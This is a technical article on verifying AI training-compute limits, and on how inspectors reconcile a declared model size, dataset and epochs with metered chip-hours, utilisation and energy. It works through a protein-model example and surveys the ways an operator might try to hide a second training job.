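# Checking declared dataset and model size against measured computing time and energy use

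## What the check compares and why a hidden job would matter

Compute reconciliation is a method for checking how the owner of artificial intelligence (AI) chips has used them. The owner declares which model it trained and on how much data. An inspector works out how much calculation that training should have taken and compares the result with the chip time and electricity use recorded by the data centre's meters. The method belongs to a small literature on how states and regulators could enforce limits on AI training when companies or governments might want to evade them.

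Such limits usually concern frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Drafters tend to write them as amounts of computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Computation on that scale, however, needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

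However, a limit on calculation would also catch scientific models that few people want to stop, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather, because these can train on the same chips. A rule-maker can exempt such narrow models, but the exemption gives an operator (the party that runs the chips and makes the declaration) a lawful reason to keep a thousand or more chips wired together and busy for weeks. The verifier (the party that checks the declaration without trusting the operator) must then consider whether a general-purpose model may be training on those chips as well. The two jobs look similar at the hardware level. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, attribute this difficulty to the fact that large training runs and other AI workloads both consist of basic arithmetic at the level of the chip.

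### The quantities involved

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Three figures describe the declared run: parameters, tokens and epochs. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model that training sets. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each input, only those are counted. Tokens are the units in which the model takes in data, such as a piece of a word in a text or an amino acid in a protein. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset, so training for two epochs on a dataset of one trillion tokens means processing two trillion tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to estimate training computation,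 include the example of a language model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, about 10 trillion in all. An inspector who knew the size of that dataset but assumed a single epoch would have underestimated the computation by a factor of 164.

A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour, whether or not it is busy, so ten chips held for a day make 240 chip-hours. The peak rate is the most FLOP/s a chip can reach in a given number format, according to its published specification. For NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, it is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers typically double the rate.

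No real training run sustains its chips' peak rate, because the chips wait for data from memory and for the results of earlier steps. Utilisation is the number of operations the model needs per second, divided by that peak rate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

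### Three estimates of one number

These quantities meet in a single identity, on which the whole check rests:

declared compute = chips × hours × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate here is per hour, which is 3,600 times the rate per second. The left side comes from the description of the model and its data, using a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. The right side comes from the data centre. The verifier can meter chips and hours and look up the peak rate, but utilisation depends on the operator's software, and an outsider mostly has to estimate it.

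The result depends heavily on the utilisation estimate. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer reported using 370,000 hours on H100 chips to train a language model. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and calculated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the true utilisation had been 25%, the same hours would have produced half as much computation.

Energy use provides a third estimate. Chips draw a lot of power when they are working, so a verifier who knows how much power a chip draws on a given kind of job can convert an electricity reading into chip-hours or operations. If the verifier controls the electricity meter, this estimate is useful because the reading does not rely on the operator's logs.

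The estimates will not match exactly even when everyone is honest. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way in a developer's figure. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from the model and from the hardware can differ by as much as a factor of two, and they would treat a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. These margins are tolerable for a regulator who wants to know roughly how large a model is, but far too loose for a verifier looking for a concealed job, because hardware that did twice the declared computation could have trained a second model as large as the declared one.

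### Where a second job could sit

To narrow this down, the verifier asks for a ledger, a list that assigns every metered chip-hour to a declared use. Metered chip-hours or energy that the ledger does not account for make up the unexplained gap. An operator with something to hide would try to leave no gap by booking the hidden hours under one of four innocent-looking entries.

The crudest way to hide a job is to run it on chips declared idle. Any large cluster has some chips awaiting repair or kept as spares, but a job on these would show up in the electricity reading, because a working chip draws far more power than an idle one. Operators might also claim that certain chips no longer work. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, broken and surplus chips count as functional until inspectors have certified their destruction.

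An operator has more room to hide a job within the declared run's own hours. Suppose it reports a utilisation of 30% but achieves 50%. The declared model then needs only three-fifths of the hours booked to it, which leaves two-fifths free on chips that the verifier expects to be busy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore propose that the verifier assume a high utilisation from the start, so that an operator gains nothing by understating its efficiency. Honest operators with mediocre software may then be unable to account for all their hours. Chips also often repeat part of a calculation to save memory, which is called recomputation. They therefore do more operations than the model strictly needs, and Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could exploit the difference.

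Hours recorded as lost to failures are hard to dispute, because failures do happen often on large clusters. Erben and colleagues put the rate at about one hardware failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 chips. A run that crashes restarts from its last saved state and repeats the work done since then. The lost hours produce no finished model that anyone could inspect.

The remaining place to hide a training job is among the trials. Before a main run, developers carry out a sweep, a set of trial runs that compare settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) or the shape of the model. Another training job would not stand out among these trials, because they are real training, come in many sizes, and produce results that developers mostly throw away. Rule-makers disagree on whether trials count. The draft agreement's definition of a training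 run includes large-scale searches over settings if they update a model's parameters. The European Commission excludes recomputation, as well as exploratory experiments that improve a model only through the lessons people draw from them. A developer who followed the European method exactly would therefore report less computation than its chips had performed, even if it had hidden nothing, and a verifier would have to add the excluded items back before comparing.

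The check assumes that the verifier knows where the chips are. Baker and colleagues treat searching for secret data centres as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones. Even a perfect record of the computing done at one facility doesn't show whether chips are running in a warehouse elsewhere.

### Why a match proves less than a mismatch

The operator has to explain any large mismatch between the declared and measured figures, and the verifier can test that explanation. If the metered hours exceed what the declared run plausibly needed, the operator may have inefficient software, a bad month of hardware faults, or a second job. If the declared computation is more than the metered chips could have done, either some of the work ran on unmetered chips or the operator inflated the declaration, perhaps to cover hours it spent on something else. The mismatch alone does not show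 which explanation is right.

A match between the declared and measured figures is much less informative than a mismatch, because it shows only that the declared run could have filled the metered hours. An operator could declare a protein model but train a language model with the same design, number of parameters and number of tokens. The declared computation would fit the metered hours exactly, the electricity reading would be close to the expected value, and the only false item in the declaration would be the word "protein".

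Similarly, Erben and colleagues consider the European version of the check highly feasible but unable to detect fraudulent reporting, because the regulator would be comparing figures that all come from the provider. If the verifier controlled the meters, the operator could no longer invent the computing hours or energy use, but it could still misreport what they were for.

The accounting can still help rule out a violation. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for one. Other methods, such as rerunning samples of the declared work, establish what some of the hours were used for, and the accounting then limits what the operator could have done with the rest.

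### The rules as they stand in December 2026

No halt or cap on frontier training that exempts narrow models is in force. In September, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discussed a slowdown that was still a proposal, along with new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Later that month, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments had agreed to keep talking and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Neither step would limit training. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judged in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries need further research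 and testing.

The most detailed text to work from is therefore a draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training means further training of an existing model, including any model that predates the agreement. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need an advance report with the code, the data and an estimate of the computation, and then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, where operators declare their workloads and verifiers may measure power use and rerun samples of the work.

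These figures are strict. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed agreements and list limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the lowest, 10²⁴, because it is below the level at which they expect models built with current algorithms to be dangerous, and because it leaves a buffer against better algorithms. Models near the state of the art in August 2025 were already slightly above that limit; Scher and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. On that trend, a hidden job of fixed size becomes more dangerous the longer an agreement lasts, so the draft would also restrict research into better training methods.

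The agreement explicitly lets its technical body authorise exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, though the United States or China could veto them. An exemption could let a training run exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight, or give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval. A separate article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

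The EU AI Act comes closest in existing law to a compulsory declaration. Its *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and number of parameters, the number of data points, the computation used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Authorities can ask to see this documentation, which contains nearly everything needed for the identity. However, the Annex sets no limits on these quantities, and a provider that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used. An estimate made that way cannot serve as a check on the computation figure it came from.

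Current European rules also do not require this documentation from an operator who claims to be training a narrow scientific model, which is the case that matters here. The duty applies to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only to simulate weather or physical systems does not count even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same reasoning would exclude a protein model.

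### A worked case

Suppose an operator has permission to train a narrow model for protein science and files a declaration. The declared model has 30 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every input. It will make two passes over a dataset of 1 trillion tokens of protein sequence, and the calculations will use 16-bit numbers. The operator will hold 1,024 H100 chips for 30 days to do this, a cluster 64 times the size at which the MIRI draft would require a declared facility.

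These figures determine how much computation the declared run needs and how many chip-hours the operator has available, but not how efficiently the software runs or how many of those hours will go to failures, trials or idle time.

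## Working out the computation a declared model and dataset imply

The verifier can calculate the declared compute before training starts, because it depends only on the description of the model and its data. For most large models, C = 6ND, where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the total number of tokens the model processes.

### Where the six comes from

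Most of the computation in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. The chip multiplies an input value by a parameter and adds the result to a running total, so each parameter requires two operations every time the model uses it. *Estimation*, a methods guide from the research group Epoch AI, counts the multiplication and addition as two floating-point operations (FLOP) even when a chip combines them in one step, because chip makers usually count them that way when they state peak rates. Running one token through a model with N parameters, called the forward pass, therefore takes about 2N operations.

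The training software then compares the model's prediction with the right answer and works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, twice as many as the forward pass, because each layer needs two matrix multiplications. One computes how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. Together, the two passes take about 6N operations per token. The verifier multiplies this by D, the size of the dataset in tokens times the number of epochs, to get the total for the training run.

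In the worked case, N is 30 billion and D is 2 trillion (two epochs of 1 trillion tokens), so

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about a third of the MIRI draft's limit and 36 times its threshold for approval.

The formula agrees well with the figures that developers publish for protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences as chatbots learn from text. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* describes a model with 6 billion parameters that processed 6.2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.23 × 10²³ FLOP for this model, and the company reports 2.37 × 10²³, about 6% more. The announcement also lists 1.5 million training steps of 4.2 million tokens each. That makes 6.3 trillion tokens, which supports the declared total.

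Overlapping figures like these help a verifier catch mistakes. Biohub, the research organisation that now distributes the models, published a later version of the same announcement, *ESM Cambrian*. Its table lists 1.26 × 10²² FLOP for all three model sizes, although the largest has 20 times as many parameters as the smallest and processed the same number of tokens. Applying the formula shows that the entry for the largest model is too low by a factor of almost 19.

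### Corrections for attention, inactive parameters and frozen parameters

Most large language and protein models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with the others in the same input. The formula leaves these comparisons out because they use no parameters. Each token needs more of them as inputs get longer, so the formula misses more computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, Erben and colleagues found that the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Most of that model's training examples were about 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues would use a more detailed formula for a model trained mainly on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens.

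The layer-by-layer formulas that Epoch AI lists imply that attention in a standard transformer adds about 12 × layers × width × input length operations per token, where width is the number of values used to represent each token. The ESM Cambrian model has 80 layers and a width of 2,560. It trained on inputs of 512 tokens for the first million steps and 2,048 tokens for the rest, so attention adds about 3.5% to the simple formula in the first stage and 14% in the second. A verifier who knows the model's shape and input lengths can make this correction, which brings the total to 2.39 × 10²³ FLOP, within 1% of the figure the company reported.

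A mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only a few of its many specialised sub-networks, so N counts only the parameters used on each token. A model with 300 billion parameters that used 30 billion of them on each token would need about as much computation per token as the dense model in the worked case. An operator that entered all 300 billion as N would overstate the model's computation tenfold.

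Developers also build new models on top of old ones whose parameters they keep fixed, or frozen. For example, *ESMC 600M*, Biohub's technical description accompanying the ESM Cambrian models, mentions a structure-prediction system, ESMFold2, that Biohub trained on top of the frozen 6-billion-parameter model. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for a frozen parameter instead of six, because the software does not have to work out how to change it. The count falls to two if the frozen model only supplies inputs to the part in training, because the error does not have to travel back through the frozen model. The developer could even run the frozen model once, store its outputs and reuse them in every epoch. An operator that counted six operations per token for each of these parameters would declare at least three times the computation they needed.

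Smaller discrepancies come from what the operator counts as a parameter or a token. Language models store a list of values for each word piece in their vocabulary, but looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic. Epoch AI uses the example of the transformer with about 210 million parameters that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A count by layers gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while 6ND gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸, mostly because some 60 million of the parameters are in these lookup tables. This hardly affects protein models, which need very small vocabularies. The two models in *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) have vocabularies of 30 tokens each.

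Proteins vary in length, so software often adds filler tokens to make the sequences in a batch equally long, and the chips process these too. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) includes filler when estimating computation. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) says the 6ND formula omits computation such as processing filler and updating the parameters after each step, and calls the formula's result a lower bound. The operator should therefore say whether its token count includes filler.

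### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a model uses each parameter about once per token. Many scientific models use each parameter far more often. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the 3D structure of proteins, is an extreme case.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the main stage of training used about 10 million samples, each a stretch of 256 residues (the amino acids in a protein chain). This stage took about a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, and four days of fine-tuning followed. *Efficient AlphaFold2 Training using Parallel Evoformer and Branch Parallelism* (2022) gives the model's parameter count as 93 million. If each residue counts as a token, D is 2.56 billion and the formula gives 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the main stage.

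A TPU v3 chip has two cores and a peak rate of 123 trillion FLOP/s, so 64 chips could have done at most 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in a week. At the 30% to 50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, they would have done 1.4 × 10²¹ to 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The formula's answer is too low by a factor of 1,000 to 1,700.

The true utilisation was probably lower, which would reduce the discrepancy. *FastFold* (2022) reports that when AlphaFold trained on NVIDIA's A100 chips, only 14.7% of the time went on matrix multiplication, the operation AI chips do fastest. Counting operations directly avoids guessing the utilisation. *SimpleFold* (2025), which presents a simpler structure predictor, lists about 31 trillion FLOP for one forward pass of AlphaFold 2. Tripling that to include the backward pass and multiplying by 10 million samples gives 9.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 650 times what 6ND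 gives and would mean the chips ran at about 20% utilisation. This estimate is rough too, because the computation in a forward pass depends on the length of the input, and AlphaFold feeds its output back through the network several times, which adds passes. Even so, a verifier who relied on 6ND would have concluded that more than 99% of the computation in an honestly declared run was unexplained.

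The discrepancy comes from the way AlphaFold represents a protein. A language model keeps one list of values for each token, while AlphaFold also keeps one for each pair of residues, and 256 residues make 65,536 pairs. It applies the same parameters to every pair, so it uses them 256 times as often as it would if it applied them once per residue. It then checks whether the pairs are geometrically consistent, using almost 17 million triangles of three residues. A third set of values covers related proteins from other species. *SimpleFold* does not use the pairs and triangles. Its smallest version has almost the same number of parameters as AlphaFold 2 but needs 66.5 billion FLOP for a forward pass, about 465 times fewer than AlphaFold 2.

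Many of the more recent structure predictors are diffusion models or close relatives, which learn by removing random noise from examples. During training, the software makes several copies of each protein, adds different noise to each copy, and runs the model on all of them. Supercomputing System AI Lab's *MegaFold* gives 48 as the usual number of copies for AlphaFold 3. *SimpleFold* uses between 8 and 24 in its main training stage, and its largest version processes 24 copies of 128 proteins at each step. A declaration that counted each protein once would understate that model's computation by a factor of 24. The article *biological molecules as language* reports that ESMFold2 also passes its internal representation of a protein through the same part of the network up to six times in training.

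Weather models often use convolutions or graph networks. A convolution moves a small filter across a grid and applies the same parameters at each position, so the amount of computation depends heavily on the size of the grid, as Erben and colleagues point out. A global grid with a point every quarter of a degree has about a million points, so applying a filter at every point uses each of its parameters about a million times per weather map. If the operator counted each map as a single example, 6ND would be too low by a factor of about a million. Counting every grid point as a token would correct this for layers that work at full resolution but overstate the computation in layers that use a coarser grid.

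A graph network passes information along links between points and applies the same parameters to each link, so two such models with the same number of parameters and amount of data can need very different amounts of computation if one has more links. Some weather models also learn by using each forecast as the input for the next, and each forecast requires another full pass through the model.

### Counting operations from the code

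The declaration has to describe the architecture and the size of the inputs, as well as the number of parameters, tokens and epochs. For a protein structure predictor, this includes the number of residues per sample, related proteins, noisy copies and repeated passes. For a weather model, it includes the grid and the links. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers supply a mathematical formula for each phase of training, with documents that let a regulator check it.

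The phases matter because the final run may depend on earlier ones. Jumper and colleagues used a trained version of AlphaFold to predict structures for about 350,000 protein sequences. They added the predictions with the highest confidence scores to the training data and trained the same architecture again from scratch. A declaration that covered only the second network would omit the training of the first.

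A verifier who has the code can use a FLOP profiler, a program that counts the operations in a model. Erben and colleagues refer to the one in DeepSpeed, an open-source library for training large models. A profiler typically follows the code through one pass or training step and records each operation and the dimensions of its input arrays. It then applies a formula to each operation. For instance, multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mkn FLOP. The verifier multiplies the total for a step by the number of steps. This method handles AlphaFold's pairs and a weather model's grid correctly because it counts a parameter every time the code uses it.

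A profiler's count still depends on the code and inputs the verifier gives it. Profilers may miss operations in custom code that developers write to make a model run faster. The amount of computation in a step can vary if inputs differ in length or the number of repeated passes changes at random, so the verifier should average over many steps with realistic data. The operator may also hand over code that differs from the code it ran. The profiler would then give an accurate count for the wrong program, and the verifier could detect the substitution only with evidence from the run itself.

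### Recomputation

During the forward pass, the software stores each layer's intermediate results for the backward pass. In a large model, these results can take up more memory than the chips have, so developers often discard most of them and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches each layer.

If the software recomputes every layer, it performs a second forward pass, and the computation per token rises from 6N to 8N. In the worked case, the chips would perform 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, although the model requires only 3.6 × 10²³. Utilisation counts only the required operations, so a cluster that recomputed every layer at a reported utilisation of 30% would be running at 40% of its peak rate.

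How much developers recompute is usually a compromise between memory and speed. The *ESM3 supplement*, a technical appendix, reports that EvolutionaryScale stored some of the results that took a lot of computation in its protein model ESM3, instead of recomputing them. Developers of structure predictors have a stronger reason to recompute, because the memory that AlphaFold's attention needs grows with the cube of the input length. *ScaleFold* (2024) reports that OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold, recomputes results for this reason, which slows its training.

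Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that regulators should count recomputation. They want developers to report all the computation they use on a project, including operations that the model did not need in theory, because exclusions would let developers leave out large parts of their work. They are concerned about developers who understate their computation to stay below a threshold, but a verifier looking for a hidden job also has to check for overstatement. In the worked case, an operator that claimed to recompute everything but had enough memory to avoid it could hide 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP of other work, 12 times the MIRI draft's threshold for approval.

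The verifier should ask for two totals, the operations the model needs and the operations the chips perform. The second is higher if the chips recompute intermediate results to save memory. The verifier can check whether this is necessary by running a few training steps without recomputation, on the same type and number of chips and with the declared batch size. If the intermediate results fit in memory, the operator needs another reason for recomputing them.

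### Whether the declared data exist

An operator could also pad the declaration with training that never takes place. Suppose the operator in the worked case declares two epochs but stops after one. Training the protein model then takes only 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, half the declared computation. The operator could use the other half for something else, and the declared total would still fit the metered hours.

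The number of parameters is hard to inflate if the verifier can inspect the finished model and count them. The verifier can't count training tokens this way, because a model takes up the same storage whether it has processed 1 trillion tokens or 2 trillion. It can, however, ask whether the declared amount of data exists.

The verifier can compare the declared size of a protein dataset with the size of public archives. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that the main archives held about 7 billion distinct sequences at the start of 2024. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that a newer collection, the ESM Atlas, covers 6.8 billion proteins. To convert sequences into tokens, the verifier needs an average length. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which describes the smallest public version of ESM3, lists 771 billion tokens and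 3.15 billion sequences, or about 245 tokens per sequence. At that length, 7 billion sequences contain about 1.7 trillion tokens.

The declared dataset of 1 trillion tokens is therefore possible, but it would use almost 60% of the public supply and be larger than the dataset for ESM3. It would also contain many near-duplicates. For ESM Cambrian, grouping proteins that were at least 70% identical produced about 2.5 billion groups, and one protein from each would provide only about 600 billion tokens. An operator that declared 5 trillion tokens of natural protein sequence would be claiming about three times what the archives hold and would have to show where the rest came from.

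A company's dataset can legitimately exceed the public supply in two ways. The company may have sequenced organisms itself, in which case it should have laboratory records and raw data to show. Or it may have generated artificial sequences with another model. ESM3's developers trained a small model to write new sequences that should fold into known structures, and produced 64 for each experimentally determined structure and five for each structure predicted by a model. A company can generate as many artificial sequences as it likes, so the public archives no longer limit the size of its dataset. The verifier would have to ask for the generating model and the computation it used, and check whether the artificial data improved the results.

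### Whether the declared epochs make sense

A dishonest operator will find it easier to claim extra passes over a dataset (epochs) than to invent a dataset, because claiming extra passes only requires changing a number in the declaration. In principle, the declared number of epochs should be open to challenge, because a model generally learns less from each further pass and eventually starts to memorise examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. A developer who pays for computing time has a reason to stop before then.

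The number of epochs in published training runs varies too much to provide a firm limit. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems* describes runs of about 2.4 epochs, and *Learning Latent Protein Languages* describes runs of four and eight. The ESM-2 models, an earlier family of protein models from Meta, were trained for many more. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) reports that they each processed about 1 trillion amino acids. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* reports that they were trained on about 65 million distinct sequences, which is about 16 billion tokens at 245 tokens each. The models must therefore have gone over their data about 60 times on average. The European Commission gives an example of a language model trained for 164 epochs.

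The ratio of tokens to parameters varies just as widely, as the following figures show. For ESM3, the number of passes over the data is the 1.8 trillion tokens reported in its supplement divided by the 771 billion unique tokens that EvolutionaryScale advertises. For ESM Cambrian, it is the average number of proteins that the model processed from each group of similar proteins.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter | Approximate passes | 6ND (FLOP) |
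|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 150M version | 150 million | 1 trillion | 6,700 | 60 | 9.0 × 10²⁰ |
| ESM Cambrian, largest | 6 billion | 6.2 trillion | 1,030 | 10 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| ESM3, largest | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 18 | 2.3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Worked case | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 67 | 2 | 3.6 × 10²³ |

The worked case looks ordinary compared with these models. It has more tokens per parameter than ESM3 but far fewer than ESM Cambrian, and its two epochs are at the low end. Training the largest ESM3 model took slightly more than the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so there are already scientific models of a size that the draft would ban without an exemption.

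For a given amount of computation, one combination of model size and dataset size gives the best result, and developers estimate it by extrapolating from small runs. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems* implies a best ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter for its 300-million-parameter model. Developers have good reason to exceed the best ratio, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less computation to use afterwards. The ESM3 developers trained extra versions of their smallest model on 300 billion tokens instead of 75 billion for this reason. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of padding, especially in a small model that many people will use.

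The verifier learns more from the operator's own evidence that further training was worthwhile. Developers normally track how well a model predicts proteins kept out of the training data. If the small runs suggested that a second epoch would barely improve those predictions, or the main run's records show that the predictions stopped improving halfway through, the operator should explain why it planned or continued the run. The operator could falsify these records, but it would have to produce both a plausible curve for training that never happened and saved versions of the model that match the curve.

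A cap on computation also limits how much an operator can overstate the computation in its declaration. In the worked example, declaring six epochs instead of two would raise the total to 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run would need an exemption from the MIRI draft's ban.

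## Checking the declared computation against metered chip-hours

The declared run in the worked case needs 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The verifier also estimates the computation from the hardware, as chips × hours × peak rate × utilisation. The utilisation is unknown, so the verifier calculates the value that would make this estimate match the declared run, then judges whether the declared software could plausibly have reached it.

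Specialists disagree about which estimate to favor. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it has the details, because hardware estimates usually need assumptions. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware estimate to regulators because it is simple, works for any training method and lets developers keep their architecture secret. A verifier looking for a hidden job needs both, because the job would show up as a difference between them.

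### Counting chips and hours

Inspectors can count the operator's 1,024 chips, and 30 days contain 720 hours, so the operator had 737,280 chip-hours available. The verifier can calculate that total without relying on anyone's logs, but needs logs to divide it among jobs.

Most large clusters run a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips and records when each one starts and stops. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many large companies also log their computing by project and that cloud providers offer customers tools for this. But there is no accepted standard for record-keeping, and it can differ even between divisions of one company.

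An operator could edit its own scheduler logs. If it rents the chips, the cloud provider's bills are better evidence, since the provider wants payment for every hour. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use these bills. They warn, however, that the bills are less valuable when the developer and the provider belong to the same company, and that a developer could split its work among several providers. An operator that owns its data centre has no such bills, so the verifier would need inspectors or meters on site.

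The records should cover individual chips. Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages for clusters of 100,000 chips, where individual logs become unwieldy, but an average could conceal a hundred chips doing other work. In the worked case, hourly records for every chip would total only 737,280 entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

Even in a published report, chip-hours can be hard to reconcile with the number of chips and the running time. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives about 2,000 chip-hours for a training phase that lasted about 20 hours on "up to" 512 chips. If all 512 had run throughout, the phase would have used more than 10,000 chip-hours. Presumably most of the chips were in use for only part of the time, but a verifier would need the scheduler's records to confirm that.

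### Choosing the peak rate

The peak rate depends on the number format. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), engineers at NVIDIA, derive the H100's rate for 16-bit numbers from its design. The chip has 132 processing units, each of which can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle, and the circuits that multiply matrices run at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying the three figures gives 989 trillion FLOP/s, the published specification.

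With 8-bit numbers the peak is 1,978 trillion FLOP/s, so an operator that declared 16-bit training but used 8-bit numbers could finish in as little as half the time. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate for the smallest format when jobs in different formats share the same chips. This is cautious for a verifier because it assumes the chips could do more computation, but an honest operator that used 16-bit numbers would appear half as efficient as it was.

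When a run mixes number formats, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak by dividing the total operations by the time they would take if each part ran at its own format's peak. If an H100 did half its operations with 16-bit numbers and half with 8-bit numbers, the effective peak would be about 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. A simple average would give 1,484 trillion, which is too high because the slower half takes up more of the time.

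A reported utilisation therefore means little unless the operator also gives the peak rate used to calculate it. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures the speed of 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak, and notes that the resulting "utilisation" can exceed 100%. Chip makers may also advertise a peak rate twice as high for sparse models, in which half the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern, but that rate would be wrong for the dense model in the worked case. The operator should also state that the reported figure is not one of the chip maker's own measures, such as the "GPU Utilization" that *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) mentions.

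Chips may also be unable to reach their published peak. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that a large matrix multiplication, which is close to ideal work for an AI chip, reached only three-quarters of the advertised rate on NVIDIA's L40S but 108% on one of NVIDIA's consumer chips. Pedersen and colleagues found that sustained matrix multiplication on an H100 lowered its clock speed to an average of 1.35 billion cycles a second, because the chip limited its own power and temperature. At that speed, the chip could not have exceeded 74% of its published peak. A verifier can run similar tests on a few of the operator's chips to find a realistic ceiling.

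### The utilisation that the declaration implies

The 1,024 chips could have done 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days at their peak rate. The declared 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP is 13.7% of that, which is the utilisation the operator is claiming if it says the main run took the whole month.

It could instead claim a higher utilisation and attribute the remaining hours to other uses. The table shows how many chip-hours the main run would need at different utilisation rates.

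| Utilisation | Chip-hours needed | Share of metered hours | Days on 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 737,280 | 100% | 30 |
| 20% | 505,600 | 69% | 20.6 |
| 30% | 337,000 | 46% | 13.7 |
| 40% | 252,800 | 34% | 10.3 |
| 50% | 202,200 | 27% | 8.2 |
| 60% | 168,500 | 23% | 6.9 |

At 40% utilisation, the main run needs about 252,800 chip-hours, and the operator has to account for the other 484,500 with trials, failures and idle time. Erben and colleagues consider 20% to 60% usual for language models, but the main run would need 337,000 more chip-hours at 20% than at 60%, a difference of almost half the month's total. The verifier therefore needs a much narrower utilisation estimate.

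### Utilisation in real training runs

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was long a reference point for utilisation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1's training on H100 chips, which is consistent with the 40% in the worked case. But Meta is a large company with engineers who specialise in raising utilisation, and several recent reports give much lower figures.

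The *EngGPT2* report gives an average utilisation of 21% for the main part of training, which took about 235,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's older A100s. Utilisation reached 31% in the best stretches. It fell to 14% when the developers trained on long inputs and to about 8% in a later phase on 64 chips, partly because of how they processed and masked the data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives 21% on the newer B300 chips when training was running steadily, and 18% when the slow period after each restart is included.

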